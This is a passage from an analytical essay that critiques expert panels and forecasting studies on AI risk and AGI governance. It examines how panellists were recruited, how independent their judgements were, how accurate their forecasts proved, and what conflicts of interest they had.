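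Few documents cover every sector, so $s$ is nearly always well below 1, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most gaps are positive for this reason alone. They also square the gaps before averaging them over the 24 risks, so too much attention raises a sector's score just as too little does. The order of the sectors is therefore more meaningful than the size of any gap.

A sector with few AI documents may still have relevant rules, because the archive leaves out most general laws that apply to AI. American banks and hospitals already operate under many such laws. A law against bank fraud covers a scammer who clones a customer's voice, even if it never mentions AI, and competition law may limit the power of a dominant AI company. The count also gives a bill that never passed the same weight as an executive order in force, and it stops before the superintelligence bills of 2026. Hung and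 colleagues therefore offer their results as a list of places to investigate. For finance, the next step would be to check which of the 17 risks existing banking rules already cover.

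## Who the experts are and what their agreement shows

These rankings depend on who did the ranking. Nobody has a track record of governing AGI, so panel organisers can't choose experts by their past results. They rely instead on criteria such as a relevant job, a list of publications or a colleague's recommendation, and each criterion admits a different group of people.

### How people got onto the panels

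Saeri and colleagues published the clearest entry rule. A panellist needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 panellists, 269 met the job condition. The rule keeps out people who have opinions about AI but little relevant experience. It probably also keeps out many sceptics, because someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated is unlikely to work on them.

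The team emailed people from a database it had compiled, asked panellists to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and posted a public self-nomination form. It could track only the first two routes, through which it invited 826 people, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 respondents therefore came through professional networks or nominated themselves, and nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

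The panel was 68% male, and 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Three people were from Latin America and two from Africa. Only nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. The panel gave most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governance actors, but most panellists belonged to neither group, so their agreement on this point might not hold in a negotiation with either. Dropout was low, though, with 79% of panellists finishing all three rounds.

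Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people who had published on digital policy or worked on it in the European institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both, so 29 people (14% of those invited) took part in all. The organisers let newcomers join in the second round and found no systematic difference between the ratings of the seven newcomers and those of the 12 returning panellists, although they could have detected only a very large difference with groups that small. With so few people, one answer can change an item's level of consensus. If 14 out of 18 respondents (78%) support an item, it has medium consensus, and a fifteenth supporter would make it high.

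### The Millennium Project's two panels

The Millennium Project's steering committee picked the 55 leaders for Phase 1 and published no selection criteria. Its list includes some of the best-known researchers in AI, but also the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a podcast host, a science-fiction author and a doctoral student. This mix is good for collecting ideas. At least eight of the 55 ran companies that build AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

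Slides for The Millennium Project's *27th Anniversary Planning Committee Meeting* (2023) state that the team interviewed "about 25" leaders and "documented another 30". The second group must include both people who replied in writing and people whose views the team took from the internet. The Millennium Project's announcement of the finished study nevertheless describes "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers". Phase 1 cannot show that 55 experts agreed on a policy, because nobody rated anything and some of those quoted may never have seen the questions. The team also printed ChatGPT's answers among the leaders', but these don't add an independent opinion, because a chatbot learns from what people have already written.

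The Millennium Project recruited participants for the Phase 2 Delphi through its national branches and other contacts. It told readers of the invitation that someone had recommended them for their experience, but it posted the invitation on its public website with the access code. The same appeal appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about human extinction, under the title *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi*. Anyone who found either page could take part.

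This open recruitment produced a more international panel than Saeri's. About 39% of the participants came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. The participants included lawyers, consultants, civil servants and two science-fiction authors. They also included at least four of the nine members of the project's AGI team, among them Glenn and Gordon. Four people hardly affect most results, but they could have given the top-rated governance model its one-vote majority.

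The Millennium Project reports that 338 people signed in and 229 answered at least one question. It says the other 113 only wanted to read the proposals, although 338 minus 229 is 109. The questionnaire had 12 questions and received 2,109 answers, or about nine per respondent if each question counts once. Later descriptions of the panel give higher numbers. The Millennium Project now describes "a large Real-Time Delphi survey of 335 people", and the publisher of Glenn's book advertises the thinking of "300 AGI experts", a figure that may come from adding the 55 leaders to the 229 respondents and rounding up.

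A reader who sees that 51% of a 335-person panel favoured a model would assume that about 171 people did. Only 179 people rated it, and 90 of them favoured it. Those who didn't rate it may have agreed, but they can't be counted as supporters.

| Panel | Who could join | Who answered | Who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | People with two years in a relevant job or three research contributions | 272, including 163 of the 826 invited through tracked channels | 214 finished three rounds |
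| Ojanen and colleagues | Invited specialists in European digital policy | 29 of 203 | 12 answered both rounds |
| The Millennium Project, Phase 1 | People the committee chose | About 25 in interviews; the rest in writing or through public statements | No rounds |
| The Millennium Project, Phase 2 | Anyone with the published code | 229 of the 338 who signed in | No rounds |

### The argument from agreement to policy

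People who cite a panel in support of a policy usually rely on an argument like this, though they rarely spell it out:

1. The panellists know the subject.
2. They reached their judgements independently.
3. The organisers asked them the right questions.
4. When knowledgeable, independent people agree, they are probably right.
5. Governments should therefore do what the panel agreed on.

Each premise can fail on its own, and the conclusion also needs a judgement about values that none of the premises supplies.

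### Whether the panellists know the subject

Saeri and colleagues let panellists decide which of the 24 risks they understood. Adding up the figures for each risk shows that the average panellist claimed expertise in more than eight. It is hard to believe that most people are experts in eight subjects as varied as biased algorithms and cyberweapons. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that the panel thought most likely to cause a catastrophe even after mitigations.

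Defenders can argue that letting experts choose their topics is still better than making everyone rate everything, and that no examining board exists for a field this new. The Millennium Project also told participants to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. The defence is reasonable for questions close to people's daily work, such as how often AI systems fail safety tests. It is much weaker for the design of a UN agency, since a machine-learning researcher may feel comfortable with that question and know nothing about treaties. An organiser could check for this problem by including a few factual questions with known but obscure answers, then comparing the ratings of people who did well on them with everyone else's.

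### Whether they judged independently

Anonymity protects Delphi panellists from pressure by famous colleagues, but it doesn't make their opinions independent, because they may have read the same papers, worked in the same institutions and learned from the same teachers. If so, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

A formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose $n$ people estimate something, their errors are equally large, and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

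$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

fully independent people. With a modest correlation of 0.1, a panel of 272 is worth about 9.7 independent people and a panel of 29 is worth about 7.6. No panel with that correlation could ever be worth more than ten. An organiser who already has a few dozen similar experts would therefore gain more from recruiting people with a different background than from doubling the panel.

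Separate panels can also share members. Stuart Russell was one of the 55 leaders, took part in the Phase 2 Delphi, and sat on the Council of Presidents' AGI panel. According to The Millennium Project's list of members, five of that panel's nine, including Glenn as chair, had already worked on or contributed to the study. If the three groups reach similar conclusions, their agreement is much weaker confirmation than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

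Shared opinions are not always a defect. Astronomers agree about the age of the universe largely because they have all seen the same good evidence, and they can point to it. The written reasons in a Delphi study are valuable because they also let readers examine the basis for agreement. Readers can see whether many panellists gave separate reasons for a rating or repeated the same one.

### Whether the organisers asked the right questions

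Panellists can agree on a question while interpreting it differently. The Millennium Project's Phase 2 report includes self-editing and autonomy in its definition of AGI, but the public invitation to the same survey mentions only novel ways of solving novel problems at or above human level. A participant who had the invitation's wording in mind could have given continuous audits a low score because nothing in that wording suggested a system that rewrites itself. The Phase 1 report contains two versions of the project's question about enforcement, and the project's 2023 slides contain a third, about what powers would make "the UN Agency" effective.

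Panellists can partly correct such problems in comments, as many did. Outsiders can correct other problems after publication, as critics of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did. Comments help less when a question is missing, because nobody can count the people who would have chosen an option that the organisers never offered.

### Whether agreement tracks the truth

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best test of expert judgement on subjects like these. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. They made forecasts, read one another's arguments and could revise their forecasts.

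The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap was especially wide on AI and that four months of discussion moved neither side much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. An organiser who recruited only specialists would have reported an extinction risk six times as high as one who recruited only superforecasters. At least one group must be badly wrong, so agreement within a group isn't enough to show that it is right.

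By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the AI questions, however, specialists did better. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

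| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The AI specialists may have come closer because specialists generally expect technology to move quickly, rather than because of their knowledge of the field. The results on climate technology suggest this, since specialists there were too optimistic. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide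 from the air by more than superforecasters did.

The results give some support to panels, since the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. But simple rules that assumed no change, or that the current trend would continue, did as well as individual forecasters, and even the median did not beat the trend. To improve on a trend line, a panel therefore has to identify where the trend will break, which is what people most want to know about AGI.

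People's accuracy on the resolved questions was also unrelated to how dangerous they thought the future was, so neither the worried nor the calm can use the scores to claim better judgement about extinction. More evidence will come in 2030. One question for that year is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the Millennium Project's 55 leaders, will have affirmed that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

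Short-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts of AI test scores at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where accuracy matters most to a regulator who wants early warning of dangerous abilities. The median forecast there was 62%, and the result was 82%.

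Longer forecasts may already be out of date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. (These famous mathematical problems are unrelated to the Millennium Project.) If that probability were spread evenly over the period, the chance of success within ten months would be about 3%. Ten months later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found, as Live Science reported. One early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but it fits the pattern of experts foreseeing progress in AI but expecting it later than it comes.

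### Who chooses to answer

People who worry about a danger are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Suppose half the experts invited to a panel are very worried about AI and are twice as likely to reply as the rest. Two-thirds of the panel will then be very worried. By Ojanen's thresholds, a statement that only the very worried support would move from no consensus to low consensus without anyone changing their mind.

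Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for surveys like this may be more concerned than other experts, and that people may be especially concerned about their own specialities. They do not estimate the size of either effect. If the team recorded how people joined, it could look for signs of the first effect by comparing the ratings of volunteers with those of people who answered a personal invitation.

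Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues kept the invitation to their 2023 survey of AI researchers vague to try to prevent this problem. They also found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about groups that researchers can identify beforehand, such as people from a particular country. But researchers can't look up how worried the non-respondents were, and 85% of the people contacted didn't reply.

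A worried panel could still be a good one, because its members may have become worried by studying the subject, just as cardiologists know more than most people about the dangers of smoking. But AI specialists cannot yet check their fears about extreme risks against data, as doctors can with death rates. Until they can, it is safest to report the panel's results separately by how panelists joined and by how worried they were at the start.

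### Conflicts of interest

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for Saeri's study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's many authors work there. The panel named finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank had no influence on the data or its interpretation, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. Other authors work for Credo AI and Trustible, which sell software for complying with AI rules, and for an AI insurance company. Some of these firms' customers would spend more if governments regulated AI strictly. Many of the authors were also panellists.

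The five researchers who designed and ran the study declare no competing interests. They argue that collecting the panellists' answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits how much any one interest could influence the results. This is true of a lone panellist, but the same measures also stop readers from checking whether people with a commercial stake gave different answers. The team could publish averages for each type of employer without identifying anyone.

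The Millennium Project's connections are closer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped pay for Phase 1. Two of the 55 leaders, Tallinn and Max Tegmark, came from the institute, and Tallinn used one of his answers to argue for its proposed six-month pause in AI development. Goertzel, who answered more of the questions than anyone else, wanted intergovernmental organisations to put resources into decentralised AGI, which his company, SingularityNET, works on. Amara Angelica, a member of the project's AGI team, edited Mindplex, a SingularityNET publication. The project used SingularityNET as its example of the decentralised model in Phase 2, but that model came third, so there is no sign that the example helped the model much.

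Excluding everyone with a stake would leave a panel with little practical knowledge, since nearly everyone who has trained the largest models works for a company that sells them. Requiring panellists to disclose their interests is better, and the UN does this for its scientific panel on AI. Organisers can also let people with a stake supply facts and arguments but leave the rating to others. Sutherland's conservation workshops gave academics this advisory role.

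### Facts, values and the public

Even if a panel were knowledgeable, independent and disinterested, its agreement would not be enough to justify a policy. Saeri's experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe, and the team remarked that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as "intolerable". Events could show the 10% estimate to be wrong. But whether a 10% chance is tolerable depends on what people would give up to reduce it, and AI experts have no special authority about that. A retired nurse and a chip designer who accept the same estimate can reasonably disagree about whether to delay new medicines for the sake of safety.

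The Millennium Project warns that AGI governance will fail if "a small circle of experts and powerful states" designs it, and describes its own method as participatory. Yet it also describes the real-time Delphi as a structured survey of experts, and the open invitation asked for people already studying or working on the subject. In Phase 1, the public's views appear mainly through a poll that Tallinn cites, in which around 60% of people under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. One Phase 2 participant wanted young people and non-technical representatives on the body that governs AGI.

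The Forecasting Research Institute surveys members of the public as well as experts and superforecasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked all three groups about mass deaths, losses from cybercrime, the slide of large economies into authoritarian rule, and government limits on releasing AI models. For many of the questions, it told respondents to assume a particular rate of AI progress, so that differences in their answers would not merely reflect different guesses about the technology. In its 2026 survey of AI's effect on society by 2040, the institute found that experts and superforecasters nearly agreed, while the public gave a different answer.

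The public's forecasts deserve less weight than its values. In the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. That is a good reason not to ask them when AGI will arrive, but not a reason to ignore their views on how much danger they should have to accept.

A better design would give each group the task it is suited to. Experts would estimate what would happen under several policies, for example with and without compulsory licensing, and publish their disagreements. A citizen panel, chosen by lot so that worried people can't select themselves, would question the experts and then say which outcome it preferred. Ojanen's respondents thought such panels would be highly desirable in the EU but doubted they would happen. An organiser could start small by adding one to the next Delphi study.
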